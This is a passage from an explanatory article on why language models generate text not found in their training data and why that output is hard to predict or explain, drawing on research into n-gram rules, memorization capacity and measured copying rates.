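# How language models produce text that is not in their training data, and why it is hard to predict or explain

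## How a language model is trained, and what counts as a new output

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers make one by running trillions of words of existing text through a neural network and adjusting the network until it predicts that text well. The finished model writes by using its predictions to produce a piece of text, adding that piece to the text so far, and running again. Much of what it writes appears nowhere in the training text, even though it had little else to learn from.

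### The training objective

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, has a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens, and a token covers 4.79 characters of English web text on average (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025, *Large language models and the entropy of English*). Developers train a model on a body of text called its corpus. The corpus for two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek holds more than 32 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and long documents such as scientific papers, according to their technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

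The first and largest stage of training, pre-training, is a single exercise repeated trillions of times. The network receives a run of tokens from the corpus, the context, and computes a next-token distribution, which is a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The training program then looks up which token really came next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, use the context "So long and thanks for" with a toy vocabulary of four words, to which their model gives the probabilities 0.44 ("all"), 0.33 ("the"), 0.15 ("your") and 0.08 ("that"). The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the true next word received. If the corpus continues with "all", the penalty is −log 0.44, or about 0.82; if it continues with "that", the penalty is about 2.53. Averaged over the T positions of a text, these penalties make up the cross-entropy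 loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the tokens, and θ is the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. After each batch of text, the training program moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct answers. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) sets the formulas beside nanoGPT, a compact public implementation in which the correct answers are the input text shifted by one token.

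The same probabilities also give the probability of a whole text. One multiplies them:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

If "all" has probability 0.44 after "So long and thanks for", and "the" then has probability 0.77, the continuation "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, and the training loss is that sum multiplied by a negative constant. Pre-training therefore amounts to making the whole corpus as probable as the network can make it.

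Nothing in this objective rewards new text. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, writes down what would minimize the loss if the network could represent any function at all. It is a table of counts:

$$p(x_{k+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_k)=\frac{\text{number of times } x_1\dots x_{k+1}\text{ occurs in the corpus}}{\text{number of times } x_1\dots x_k\text{ occurs in the corpus}}$$

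A program that wrote from this table could only reproduce text from its corpus, because each new token must have followed the entire preceding text somewhere in it. Real networks match the table only partly. Izzo compared the next-token probabilities of the Pythia models, a family of open research models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, with the counts in their training corpus, using a sample of contexts balanced by length and frequency. For 20% of the contexts, the two distributions agreed almost perfectly. Their total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of next tokens, was at most 0.0056. For the other 80% they differed, sometimes completely. New text has to come from these differences and from contexts that are not in the table.

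### From a context to an answer

The network inside nearly every current model is a transformer. It turns each token of the context into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention adds information from the vectors of earlier tokens to each vector, and the feed-forward step then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the program multiplies the last token's vector with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary, which gives every token a score. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The larger of the two DeepSeek-V4 models has 61 layers, vectors of 7,168 numbers and 1.6 trillion weights, of which 49 billion take part in the computation for any one token. Softmax never yields exactly zero, so every token has some probability after every context, however small, and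 so does every possible text.

A program generates text by picking a token from the distribution, appending it to the context and computing the next distribution. Jurafsky and Martin note that always picking the most probable token gives generic and often repetitive text. Most systems therefore sample, which means they choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, usually after adjusting those probabilities with a setting such as temperature.

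After pre-training, a model can continue documents but does not reliably answer questions, so developers add post-training. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe three steps for the open Olmo 3 models. They trained the model on example answers, then on pairs of a better and a worse answer, and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a check. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the pre-training of the smaller Olmo 3 model at 5.93 trillion tokens and the post-training of the family at 45 billion, less than 1% of that. How much ability post-training adds is less clear. Izzo relies on evidence that common post-training methods mostly make a useful answer more likely on the first try, without extending what the model can work out by reasoning. Ettinger and colleagues credit the training on answer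 pairs with reasoning gains that example answers alone did not give. Post-training starts from a network that already writes fluent text, so that fluency comes from pre-training.

### Counting the possible sequences

Even a text of a few tokens can be absent from a large corpus. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, different ten-token sequences. A corpus of 10¹³ tokens can contain at most 10¹³ of them, or one in 10³⁴, because each has to start at some position in the corpus. Larger corpora also cover only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model was trained on 33 trillion tokens, but its vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens allows about 10⁵¹ ten-token sequences. Even for three-token sequences, a vocabulary of 50,000 allows 1.25 × 10¹⁴ combinations, more than a corpus of 10¹³ tokens can contain.

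On its own, this shows almost nothing about language models, because ten tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary are almost certain to be both new and gibberish. The predictability of English gives a rough estimate of how small a share makes sense. Scheibner and colleagues had several models predict real text and measured how uncertain each next token remained. The uncertainty kept falling as the context grew, out to about 10,000 characters. They argue that for some kinds of text, it must drop below half a bit per character once the context has established the kind of text (a bit is the uncertainty of one fair coin toss). Assuming a more generous full bit per character, a given context has about 2⁴⁸, or 3 × 10¹⁴, plausible ten-token continuations (about 48 characters), out of the 10⁵⁰ that the vocabulary of OLMo 2 allows.

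That estimate is crude, but it supports two conclusions. Sensible sequences are such a tiny fraction of all sequences that a program cannot produce them by luck. Across all contexts, there are also far too many of them for any corpus to hold, so anyone who writes sensibly at any length will write something new. People do this constantly. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) compared human-written documents with a corpus of 360 billion tokens, after removing overlapping documents from the corpus. At every token, they measured how far back the preceding text matched some passage in the corpus. At the median, the match was six tokens long, and the writer's exact wording over any longer stretch was not in the corpus.

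So a model that writes an unseen ten-token sequence has done nothing unusual, since ordinary emails also contain such sequences. The model's accuracy still needs explaining. Nearly all of the 10⁴⁷ possible sequences are absent from the corpus and nearly all are nonsense, yet the model puts most of its probability on the few that make sense.

### What "new" can mean

New wording is the easiest kind of novelty to measure. Researchers split an output into n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. The output's lexical novelty is the share of its n-grams that do not occur in the training corpus. This share is a poor measure of novelty in long passages, because a close paraphrase of a training document can score as entirely new.

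New content is harder to pin down. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, define the semantic novelty of an output y as its distance in meaning from the nearest document d in the corpus C:

$$\min_{d\in C}\bigl(1-\cos(\phi(y),\phi(d))\bigr)$$

The function φ is a separate network that turns texts into vectors, giving texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine is 1 when the directions are the same. A paraphrase of a training document scores near zero on this measure. Davydov and colleagues use it to separate reproduction, where the content already exists in the corpus, from composition, where a text is coherent and correct but unlike any single training document. They acknowledge that the formula is not enough on its own, since nonsense is also far from every document. When they compared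 tasks such as school mathematics and factual questions, they therefore kept only the correct answers.

The most demanding sense of a new output is a new result that is correct. For example, a model may be asked to add two twenty-digit numbers. There are about 10⁴⁰ such pairs, so the corpus almost certainly does not contain the sum, and the answer is objectively right or wrong. A model that consistently gets such sums right cannot be looking them up. The same holds for a working program or a valid proof of a previously unproved statement, although it is harder to establish that nobody had written those down before. Such results bear most directly on the claim that a language model is a "stochastic parrot", stringing together remembered phrases by their probabilities.

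A false sentence about a river can be new in wording and content without being a result, and a correct sum involves no new idea. Evidence that an output is new in one of these senses does not show that it is new in the others, and much public argument about "original" output gets this wrong.

### What "unpredictable" can mean

A model will usually give different answers to the same question because sampling is random. If each token of a hundred-token answer had a probability of one half, then by the product rule that exact answer would come up about once in 10³⁰ attempts. This randomness is well understood, because the program computes the probabilities explicitly before it draws each token. If it always takes the most probable token instead, the same model and context will in principle give exactly the same text.

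Training is another source of unpredictability, because the training seed, a number that fixes the random starting weights and the order of the data, also affects what a model computes. Izzo examined Pythia models that other researchers had retrained on the same corpus with different seeds. Among models with 70 million weights, two runs differed from each other, on average, by more than the models differed from the corpus counts. In the larger models he compared, the reverse was true. The corpus evidently does not fully determine the trained network, though it seems to determine more as networks grow.

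Developers also fail to foresee what their own models will be able to do, for reasons unrelated to randomness. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) noted that the overall loss falls smoothly enough for developers to plan around as models, corpora and computing power grow. Particular skills are harder to predict. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time, compared with 8% at 13 billion weights and 80% at 175 billion. Those models are out of date, but the reasoning still applies. The loss is an average over the whole corpus, and any one skill affects only a small part of it, so a skill can improve abruptly while the average hardly changes. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, which is harder to forecast than the seasonal average. They add that some abilities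 stay unknown even in a finished model until a user happens to type an input that reveals them.

### A black box with every number on record

Jurafsky and Martin call the network a black box as a teaching device, so that readers can learn what goes in (tokens) and what comes out (a distribution) before a later chapter explains the middle. In a more troubling sense, a black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose intermediate steps they do not understand, even when they have every number in those steps on record. Olmo 3 is a black box in this second sense. Ettinger and colleagues released its weights, intermediate versions, training text and code, and the logs of its training runs, so anyone with enough hardware can repeat every multiplication behind an answer. But they cannot tell from the resulting billions of numbers why the model produced one word instead of another,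 or what it would have written if the question had been slightly different. Some companies also withhold their weights, which is a separate problem, and publishing those weights would let people inspect the steps without explaining them.

The people who build these systems are in the same position. DeepSeek's engineers designed the network for DeepSeek-V4, chose the corpus and had access to every weight at every step. The loss sometimes jumped suddenly during training, and they found two modifications that kept it stable. *DeepSeek-V4* says that why the two work "remains an open question for now".

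Izzo points out that there are two things to explain, how the training data leads to the model's behaviour and how the weights produce that behaviour. The two questions about new text roughly correspond to these. The first is how a model can produce new text that makes sense when its training objective rewards only the prediction of existing text. The second is why a particular new output is so hard to explain when both the data and the arithmetic can be laid out in full.

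## From counts in the training text to probabilities for unseen text

The table of counts that would minimize the training loss gives probability zero to every text outside the corpus. Engineers met this problem long before neural networks, because early language models were tables of counts. An n-gram model is a table of this kind that uses only the last n − 1 words to predict the next one. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), an introduction to neural networks, puts the practical limit at n = 4 or 5, since no corpus is large enough to repeat most longer sequences. Such short contexts often leave out the word that matters. For example, a 3-gram model predicts the word after "London is the biggest city in" from "city in" alone, without using "London".

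A longer context is more informative but less likely to be in the corpus. A program that writes sensible new text has to treat a context that is missing from the corpus like others that appear in it.

### A corpus of three sentences

A small corpus contains three sentences: "the cat sat", "the cat slept" and "the dog sat". Only "sat" follows "the dog", so counting gives "sat" probability 1 and "slept" probability 0 in that position. A rule that ignores which animal the sentence names uses the verbs from all three sentences. One of the three is "slept", so the rule gives "slept" probability 1/3 after "the dog". Since "dog" follows "the" in one sentence out of three, "the dog slept" has probability 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9.

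| Sentence | In the corpus? | Probability by counting | Probability when the rule ignores the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| the cat sat | yes | 1/3 | 4/9 |
| the cat slept | yes | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| the dog sat | yes | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| the dog slept | no | 0 | 1/9 |

Statisticians call this step marginalizing. The rule adds up the counts over every word that could stand in a position, so the word's identity no longer matters. An older remedy is back-off, which shortens the context when the full one is rare or absent. The corpus never contains "a cat", so a back-off model drops the "a", uses the counts of what follows "cat", and gives "sat" and "slept" 1/2 each. Back-off does little for "the dog slept", because "slept" never follows "dog" in the corpus. "Slept" gets a positive probability only once the model has dropped the entire context. Its probability is then 1/9, its share of all the words in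 the corpus, and the most probable next word is "the".

Marginalizing can generalize too far. If the corpus also contained "the cat purred", the same rule would assign probability to "the dog purred". Ignoring the animal is right for only some verbs, and the rule doesn't distinguish them from the rest.

On the three training sentences, the rule also does worse than the table, with an average penalty per sentence of 1.27 compared with 1.10. But on the new sentence "the dog slept", the rule's penalty is 2.20 and the table's is infinite. A network on its first pass through a large corpus likewise sees mostly new text in each batch. Only patterns shared with earlier batches can lower its penalty on that text, and this is the first pressure on it to generalize.

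### How well simple rules describe a real model

Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, measured how far rules of this simple kind describe the predictions of a trained transformer. His rules do one of three things with each recent token of the context: keep it, drop it, or ignore its identity. If C is the context and σ is the list of instructions, one for each token, the rule gives a candidate next token t the probability

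$$R_\sigma(t\mid C)=\frac{\#\{S_\sigma(C)\,t\}}{\#\{S_\sigma(C)\,*\}}$$

Here S_σ(C) is the pattern left after applying the instructions, the asterisk stands for any single token, and # is the number of matches in the corpus. For the context "the dog", keeping "the" and ignoring "dog" gives the pattern "the \*". The pattern "the \* slept" occurs once and "the \*" with any word after it occurs three times, which gives the 1/3 from before. Dropping "dog" instead removes its position as well, so the rule uses the words that come directly after "the", which are only "cat" and "dog".

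Nguyen trained a transformer with 160 million weights on TinyStories, a corpus of 480 million tokens of simple children's stories generated by GPT-4. He ran the model on 100 held-out stories, about 22,000 tokens in all. At each token, he searched several hundred rules that use at most the last seven tokens for the one whose distribution was closest to the model's. He then recorded the top-1 agreement, or how often the model and that rule had the same most probable next token.

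| Rules allowed | Agreement with 1 token of context | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 7 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back-off only, one fixed rule | 30.0% | 48.7% | 54.6% | 56.7% |
| Best rule that keeps an unbroken run of the latest tokens | 30.0% | 52.2% | 61.5% | 65.6% |
| Best rule that keeps or drops any token | 30.0% | 53.1% | 64.8% | 71.1% |
| Best rule that keeps, drops or ignores any token | 30.0% | 54.3% | 68.8% | 78.0% |

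The table measures closeness by total variation distance. When Nguyen instead compared distributions by their largest difference on any single token, agreement rose slightly to 79%, his main result. For a model with 1.4 billion weights, trained on 4.4 billion tokens of Wikipedia, agreement was 68%.

The rules matched the TinyStories model's top choice more often than that choice matched the story's actual next word, which it did only 70% of the time. Some of the agreement must therefore be on tokens that the model got wrong. Allowing rules to ignore tokens, as well as keep or drop them, raises the agreement by seven points. In one held-back story, a character called Roxy "loved to climb". After "Roxy loved to", the model and the best rule both chose "play" first. As in the dog example, the rule ignored part of the context. It kept the preceding full stop and the words "loved to" but ignored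 the name, so it drew on what all sorts of characters in the corpus loved to do.

Top-1 agreement compares only the first choice, and two distributions with the same first choice can differ widely in the rest. The total variation distance between the model and the best rule averaged 0.27 on TinyStories and 0.39 on Wikipedia. A more serious problem is that Nguyen chose each rule after seeing the model's prediction. With enough rules to choose from, a perfect score is trivial. For example, if every token in the vocabulary had a rule that always predicted it, one of those rules would always agree with the model. Nguyen raises this objection and answers that such crude rules would be far from the model's distributions, whereas the distances in his experiment shrank as he allowed richer rules. That answers the triviality objection, but his result still only describes predictions after the fact.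 The back-off rule is a fairer test of prediction because it was fixed in advance, and it agreed with the model 57% of the time on TinyStories and 44% on Wikipedia.

The figures are also per token. If disagreements were independent, 79% agreement per token would mean that the rules and the model agreed on ten consecutive tokens about 9% of the time. Matching output also does not show that the network performs anything like a search for patterns in its corpus, which it cannot access after training.

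### From simple rules to longer ones

Early in training, the TinyStories model's predictions moved towards rules of every length. Later they moved away from rules that use four tokens or fewer but kept getting closer to those that use six or seven. The best-fitting rule also became a better predictor of the actual story. Nguyen compares this to a curriculum in which easy material comes first.

Nguyen also trained five copies of the model that differed only in the order of their training text, and compared their predictions for about 6,000 seven-token contexts. When the five copies made very similar predictions, one of the n-gram rules usually gave a similar prediction too. This is expected for frequent contexts, because the training objective pushes every copy towards the same counts. It was also true of many rare contexts, where the model apparently used the statistics of a shorter context,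 much as back-off does. Nguyen suggests treating the predictions that varied between copies as noise, but it is at least as likely that some of them follow regularities his rules cannot represent.

Nguyen's most useful distinction is between the form of a prediction and its selection. The form is the function that links the prediction to the corpus, such as "count what follows 'loved to' after any name". The selection is the choice of that function over hundreds of others for a given context. The experiment is evidence that the form is often simple, but it doesn't explain the selection, and Nguyen says explicitly that he describes predictions without explaining them. Explaining them would require predicting which rule the model will follow in a context nobody has tried. In the toy corpus, this means predicting when the model will ignore the animal, and most of what one would call knowledge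 of cats and dogs consists of knowing when to ignore it.

Nguyen also doubts that rules about literal tokens can fully explain stronger models. A request for a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics, for example, has few useful n-gram matches in the training text. He speculates that a large model may apply rules to categories of words and ideas, much as his rules apply to tokens, but he does not know how to write such rules down.

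### Larger models

When Nguyen increased his models from 160 million to 1.4 billion weights, they predicted the text better, but their agreement with the best rule barely changed. On Wikipedia, agreement rose from 64% to 65% with seven tokens of context and fell from 26% to 24% with one. Later work has made the same comparison with larger models.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, studied more than 1,400 saved versions of models with up to 12 billion weights, including two kinds of network that are not transformers. They tested the models on words in sentence contexts that were absent from the training corpora. A word's overall frequency, its n-gram probability, and its similarity in meaning to the words before it together explained up to 98% of the variance in the probabilities the models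 gave. In all the models, these probabilities followed single-word frequency first and longer n-grams later in training, and the larger models' probabilities ended up further from those of short n-grams.

The 98% is the highest value that any combination of model and training stage reached, and it concerns only one number per context, the probability of the word that came next. Much of the variation in that number comes from some words being more common than others. A formula can capture this variation well and still fail to predict which of two equally common words a model gives a higher probability. The similarity measure deserves more attention because it goes beyond counting exact strings, but Michaelov and colleagues know of no direct evidence that models use such similarity to make their predictions.

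*On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) also finds that larger models match short n-grams less closely. It uses 3,085 unfinished sentences that psychologists wrote for experiments, such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a", and ranks the possible next words by 5-gram scores from Wikipedia and by the probabilities of the Pythia models. The correlation between the rankings was 0.57 for the model with 70 million weights and 0.44 for the model with 2.8 billion. The larger models also came closer to the words that people supplied, such as "hive". Some of the mismatch with the 5-gram scores may arise because Wikipedia is not the corpus on which the Pythia models were trained. But that difference is the same for every model, so it cannot easily explain why the correlation falls with size.

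Simple counts are still related to what larger models get right. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), Kim, Chung and colleagues trained models with 3.36 billion weights on three different web corpora. On all eight tests compared at that size, accuracy was higher for the corpus whose word frequencies better matched the test's. Because the corpora also differ in other ways, Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison within one corpus. They kept only the documents that brought its word frequencies closer to those of seven target tests, and trained models with 1.34 billion weights on equal amounts of text. Accuracy on the target tests rose with each step closer to their word frequencies, while accuracy on four other tests did not show this trend. Choosing documents by their words also means choosing them by their subject, so this is not evidence that word frequencies alone raised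 accuracy. Kim and colleagues also did not compare next-token distributions.

The n-gram comparison covers models with up to 12 billion weights, less than a hundredth of the size of the larger DeepSeek-V4 model. Within that range, larger models tend to depend less on short runs of exact words, but extrapolating the trend to much larger models is risky.

### Limited capacity

The second pressure towards generalizing is that the network is too small to store its corpus. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated how much a transformer can store by training small ones on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens, which a program drew at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. A random string contains no pattern to learn, so a model can only predict it better than chance by storing something about it. The amount stored follows from the probabilities.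 For N strings of S tokens and a vocabulary of size V, it is

$$\text{bits memorized}=N S\log_2 V+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 p_\theta(x_i)$$

The first term is the full information in the strings, 704 bits each. The second term is negative, and its size is the number of bits still needed to write the strings down with the trained model's help. As the researchers added strings, the total memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

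The figure depends on the setting. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares it with an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per weight for invented facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 from an experiment with random labels. Morris and colleagues measured capacity only in models of up to about 20 million weights, so applying their figure to larger models is extrapolation.

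The exact number of bits per weight hardly matters for the argument about whole corpora. Meta's smallest Llama 3 model of 2024 has 8 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it can store about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 tokens. If English carries about one bit per character even for a good predictor, as in the estimate above, the corpus holds about 72 trillion bits, 2,500 times the model's capacity. Even if every bit of the model's 32 gigabytes on disk stored text, the corpus would be about 280 times too large. A network this much smaller than its corpus can lower its loss on the whole corpus only by storing what many passages share. One rule that covers all animals takes less room than a separate entry for each animal, and it also covers sentences that are not in the corpus.

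When Morris and colleagues trained models on real web text instead of random strings, the results depended on the amount of data, as they expected. The models memorized collections small enough to fit in their weights. Predictions on unseen text got worse as the information in a collection approached the model's capacity, then improved rapidly once it exceeded that capacity. One theory the researchers offer is that a model that can no longer store each passage separately has to share information between passages.

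Their summary, that models memorize until they are full and then begin to generalize, is probably too simple. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, dispute it with experiments that resemble the toy corpus on a larger scale. They invented a language of 250 words in five groups of 50. Any word in group M could precede any word in group N, giving 2,500 possible pairs, some of which they held back from training. Within about 1,000 training steps, a small transformer learned to predict N-words after M-words, including in the held-back pairs. In a second invented language, the probabilities of training strings and held-back strings rose together from the start. They approached the probabilities that a model would assign if it had learned the grammar without memorizing any particular string. Memorization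 came later, and in the larger models it made predictions for held-back strings worse.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Morris and colleagues varied the size of the collection and mostly looked at models after long training, whereas Wang and colleagues followed models through time on a fixed collection. A model trained repeatedly on a small collection can learn the general pattern first and later overwrite part of it. Similarly, when Nguyen trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on the TinyStories collection ten times over, its predictions from short contexts became worse as it memorized the stories. Invented grammars have no exceptions, which makes early generalization easier than it would be with English, but the experiments with them are still good evidence that a network can generalize before it runs out of room to memorize. Limited room matters because it prevents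 the network from falling back on memorization later.

### When a model treats unseen text like its training text

A diffusion language model shows the same shift in another way. It starts with a full-length sequence of random tokens and revises all the positions together over many steps, rather than writing from left to right. The training program replaces some of the tokens in a real passage with random ones and adjusts the network to give the original tokens high probability. In *Language Diffusion Models are Associative Memories Capable of Retrieving Unseen Data*, Pham, Zaki and colleagues (2026) used this process to test how strongly a model is drawn back to particular texts. They replaced tokens in a passage, let the model revise it, and counted how many of the replaced tokens returned to their original values. If a model restores a passage even after many of its tokens are replaced,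 the passage has a wide basin of attraction, meaning that many different starting points lead back to it.

They trained 162 models of three sizes on portions of a standard collection of English sentences, from a ten-thousandth of it to the whole. Models trained on very little data restored their training passages perfectly but altered the words of unseen ones. With more data, models restored training passages less accurately and unseen passages more accurately, until they restored both equally well. Larger models needed more data to reach that point, as the capacity argument implies. In one example, a model trained on a small portion restored a damaged training sentence word for word, while a model of the same size trained on the full collection replaced some of the words and produced a different sentence.

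Pham and colleagues caution that a high rate of restored tokens on unseen text may only reflect good prediction from the undamaged words, without any real basin around the passage. A low rate can also mislead, because a good alternative wording counts as a failure. They also point out that repairing a damaged passage is different from producing it from scratch, so their rates don't measure how often a model would copy its training text.

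The result applies only partly to chatbots. A model that writes from left to right has no repair process and hence no basins of this kind, and the models in the experiment were far smaller than current ones. But both types are trained to make the real token probable given the tokens around it or before it. Morris and colleagues found a direct parallel in left-to-right models. They gave their models the opening of a passage and checked whether the models continued it word for word. With enough training data, the models did this about as often for unseen passages as for training passages. This comparison is an average, and the researchers had first removed all duplicates from the text, so it does not cover a passage that a corpus repeats thousands of times.

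## How much of the output is copied, and how much is new

A network that has learned general patterns could still copy much of its output, because pre-training also rewards it for assigning high probability to exact passages from the corpus. Researchers can check for copying when a developer has published the corpus, by having the model write freely and then searching the corpus for what it wrote.

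### Scoring one sentence

Lexical novelty is the share of a text's n-grams (runs of n tokens) that do not occur in the corpus, and it depends heavily on n. Suppose a corpus consists of "the old dog slept by the fire" and "the cat sat by the door", and a model writes "the old cat slept by the door". If each word is one token, the sentence's lexical novelty is as follows.

| n | Runs of n words in the sentence | Runs that are not in the corpus | Lexical novelty |
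|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | none | 0% |
| 2 | 6 | "old cat", "cat slept" | 33% |
| 3 | 5 | "the old cat", "old cat slept", "cat slept by" | 60% |
| 4 | 4 | all | 100% |
| 5 | 3 | all | 100% |

The score never falls as n grows, because if a run of words is in the corpus, so are all the shorter runs inside it. The match length that Liu and colleagues measured for human documents doesn't require choosing n. Here the matches that end at each word are 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3 words long, an average of 1.9.

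When text is compared with a real corpus, single tokens are almost never new and long runs of tokens almost always are, whether a person or a model wrote the text. A finding that 90% of a model's ten-token runs are new therefore means little without the corresponding figure for human writing, measured against the same corpus.

### Model output beside human writing

McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2023), in *How Much Do Language Models Copy From Their Training Data?*, made this comparison for four models with a set of tests called RAVEN. A transformer, an LSTM (an older type of network) and Transformer-XL, which combines elements of both, were trained on the same 103 million words of Wikipedia. The fourth model, OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), was trained on 7.7 billion words of web text. The researchers gave each model 1,000 openings from documents outside its training set and had it continue each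 one for about 1,000 words. The baseline was the human author's own continuation. A run of words counted as copied if it occurred in the training set or earlier in the same document.

Sequences of up to six words were less often new in the models' text than in text written by people. Longer sequences were more often new in the models' text, and fewer than 5% of any model's ten-word sequences were copied from its training data. These results are for a common sampling method that allows only the 40 most probable tokens at each step, which rules out unusual choices. When the researchers sampled from the full distribution, the models produced more new sequences than people at every length, but the text was of lower quality.

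Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using RUSTY-DAWG*, repeated the comparison on a much larger scale, using the Pythia models and their training corpus of 334 billion tokens. RUSTY-DAWG is an index that finds the longest match in the corpus at each position of a text, and its search time does not grow with the size of the corpus. The largest Pythia model, with 12 billion weights, generated 500 documents of 1,000 tokens each without a prompt, sampling from the full distribution.

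| Study | Length of run | New in the models' text | New in human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCoy and colleagues, Wikipedia models | 2 words | 2–3% | 6% |
| McCoy and colleagues, Wikipedia models | 3 words | 17–22% | 31% |
| Merrill and colleagues, largest Pythia model | 2 tokens | 8% | 5% |
| Merrill and colleagues, largest Pythia model | 10 tokens | 93% | 98% |
| Merrill and colleagues, largest Pythia model | 100 tokens | 99% | 100% |

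Short runs of tokens were new more often in the Pythia model's text than in people's, but runs of more than four tokens were new less often, the opposite of the earlier result. The sampling method probably explains the difference between the results for short runs, since the earlier models also wrote more new short runs than people when they sampled from the full distribution. Merrill and colleagues suggest that the larger models and corpus may explain the difference for long runs.

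The human baseline is another likely cause. Merrill and colleagues first used documents that the Pythia developers had held back from training, much as McCoy and colleagues had done. Against that baseline, the Pythia model also looked more original than people at every length. But 25% of the documents shared a run of 50 tokens with the training text, and 2.4% appeared in it in full, so the researchers switched to Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the corpus was complete. Similar duplicates in the earlier study's human text may have made its models look more original than they were. The newer posts and papers are a more trustworthy baseline. By that standard, the Pythia model copied about 7% of its ten-token runs, compared with 2% for people.

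That 7% depends partly on how the program chooses each token. With a temperature of 0.5, a setting that shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, the share of new ten-token runs fell from 93% to 71%, and it was 69% when the program always took the most probable token. The average match with the corpus was also longer for the largest Pythia model (6.2 tokens) than for the smallest (4.2). For the Reddit posts, it was 4.7. McCoy and colleagues had found no clear effect of size among four versions of GPT-2, so the Pythia result needs to be repeated in other model families.

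A few copies are far longer than average. Several times, GPT-2 copied an entire passage of more than 1,000 words from its training set. McCoy and colleagues suspect that these long copies result from repetition in the corpus. Copied runs of 100 words occurred more than ten times in the training set on average, whereas a randomly chosen run of that length typically occurred once. The Wikipedia corpus, for example, contains 159 articles about editions of the Boat Race, a rowing competition, and they share many sentences. One 100-word run that all three Wikipedia models produced occurs 56 times in the corpus. The largest Pythia model likewise reproduced 64 tokens of a standard software licence that appears about 45,000 times in its corpus.

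All of these models are small and old by current standards. The search needs the full corpus, so outsiders cannot repeat it for commercial models whose developers keep their corpora private.

### New sentence structures and new words

A model could avoid copying long runs of words and still work from templates, by replacing some nouns and verbs in a sentence it has seen. To test for this, McCoy and colleagues used a program to work out the grammatical structure of each sentence in the training text and the output, ignoring the words themselves. Of the sentences that Transformer-XL wrote, 83% had a structure that no training sentence had, compared with 82% of the sentences in the human text.

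The size of that figure is not very surprising, because a long sentence can have an enormous number of structures, just as ten tokens can form an enormous number of sequences. The close match with human writing is better evidence, because a program that filled in templates should fall well short of the human figure. Individual pairs of words were new less often. Only 7% of Transformer-XL's grammatical links between two words, such as "dog" as the subject of "barked", were absent from the training set, compared with 13% for people. So the sentences were new arrangements of mostly familiar pairs. Programs that analyse grammar make mistakes, particularly on unusual sentences, and the researchers dropped three of their seven measures after checking such cases by hand.

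They also examined words that GPT-2 had made up, such as "Swissified" and "IKEA-ness". It can make up words because its tokens include pieces of words. The researchers judged 96% of the new words to be well formed, compared with 99% of the new words in human text. In one case, GPT-2 added a plural "s" to "LHAW", an abbreviation that appeared earlier in the text but nowhere in the training set, so it is very unlikely to have copied the plural or modelled it on that of a similar word. McCoy and colleagues take such cases as signs that GPT-2 had learned something like a rule for adding endings.

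GPT-2's new words were worse in meaning than in form. Only 21% clearly suited their context, compared with 33% for people, and 7% were clearly unsuitable, compared with 0.1% for people. GPT-2 also wrote a new sentence that gave a device's weight as 1,240 pounds, or 735 kilograms, but 1,240 pounds is about 562 kilograms.

### Distance in meaning

Because lexical novelty cannot detect paraphrase, Davydov and colleagues measure how far an output is in meaning from the nearest document in the corpus.

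Comparing every output closely with every document would take far too long, so they proceed in three steps.

1. **Retrieve.** They cut the corpus into overlapping pieces of 512 tokens and compute a vector for each. For every output, the program fetches the 100 pieces whose vectors are closest to the output's.
2. **Re-rank.** A slower and more precise network compares the output with those 100 pieces token by token. It does this for stretches of 50 to 500 tokens and keeps the highest similarity for each stretch.
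3. **Calibrate.** The researchers repeat both steps for human text that is not in the corpus, and divide the model's similarity by the median human similarity.

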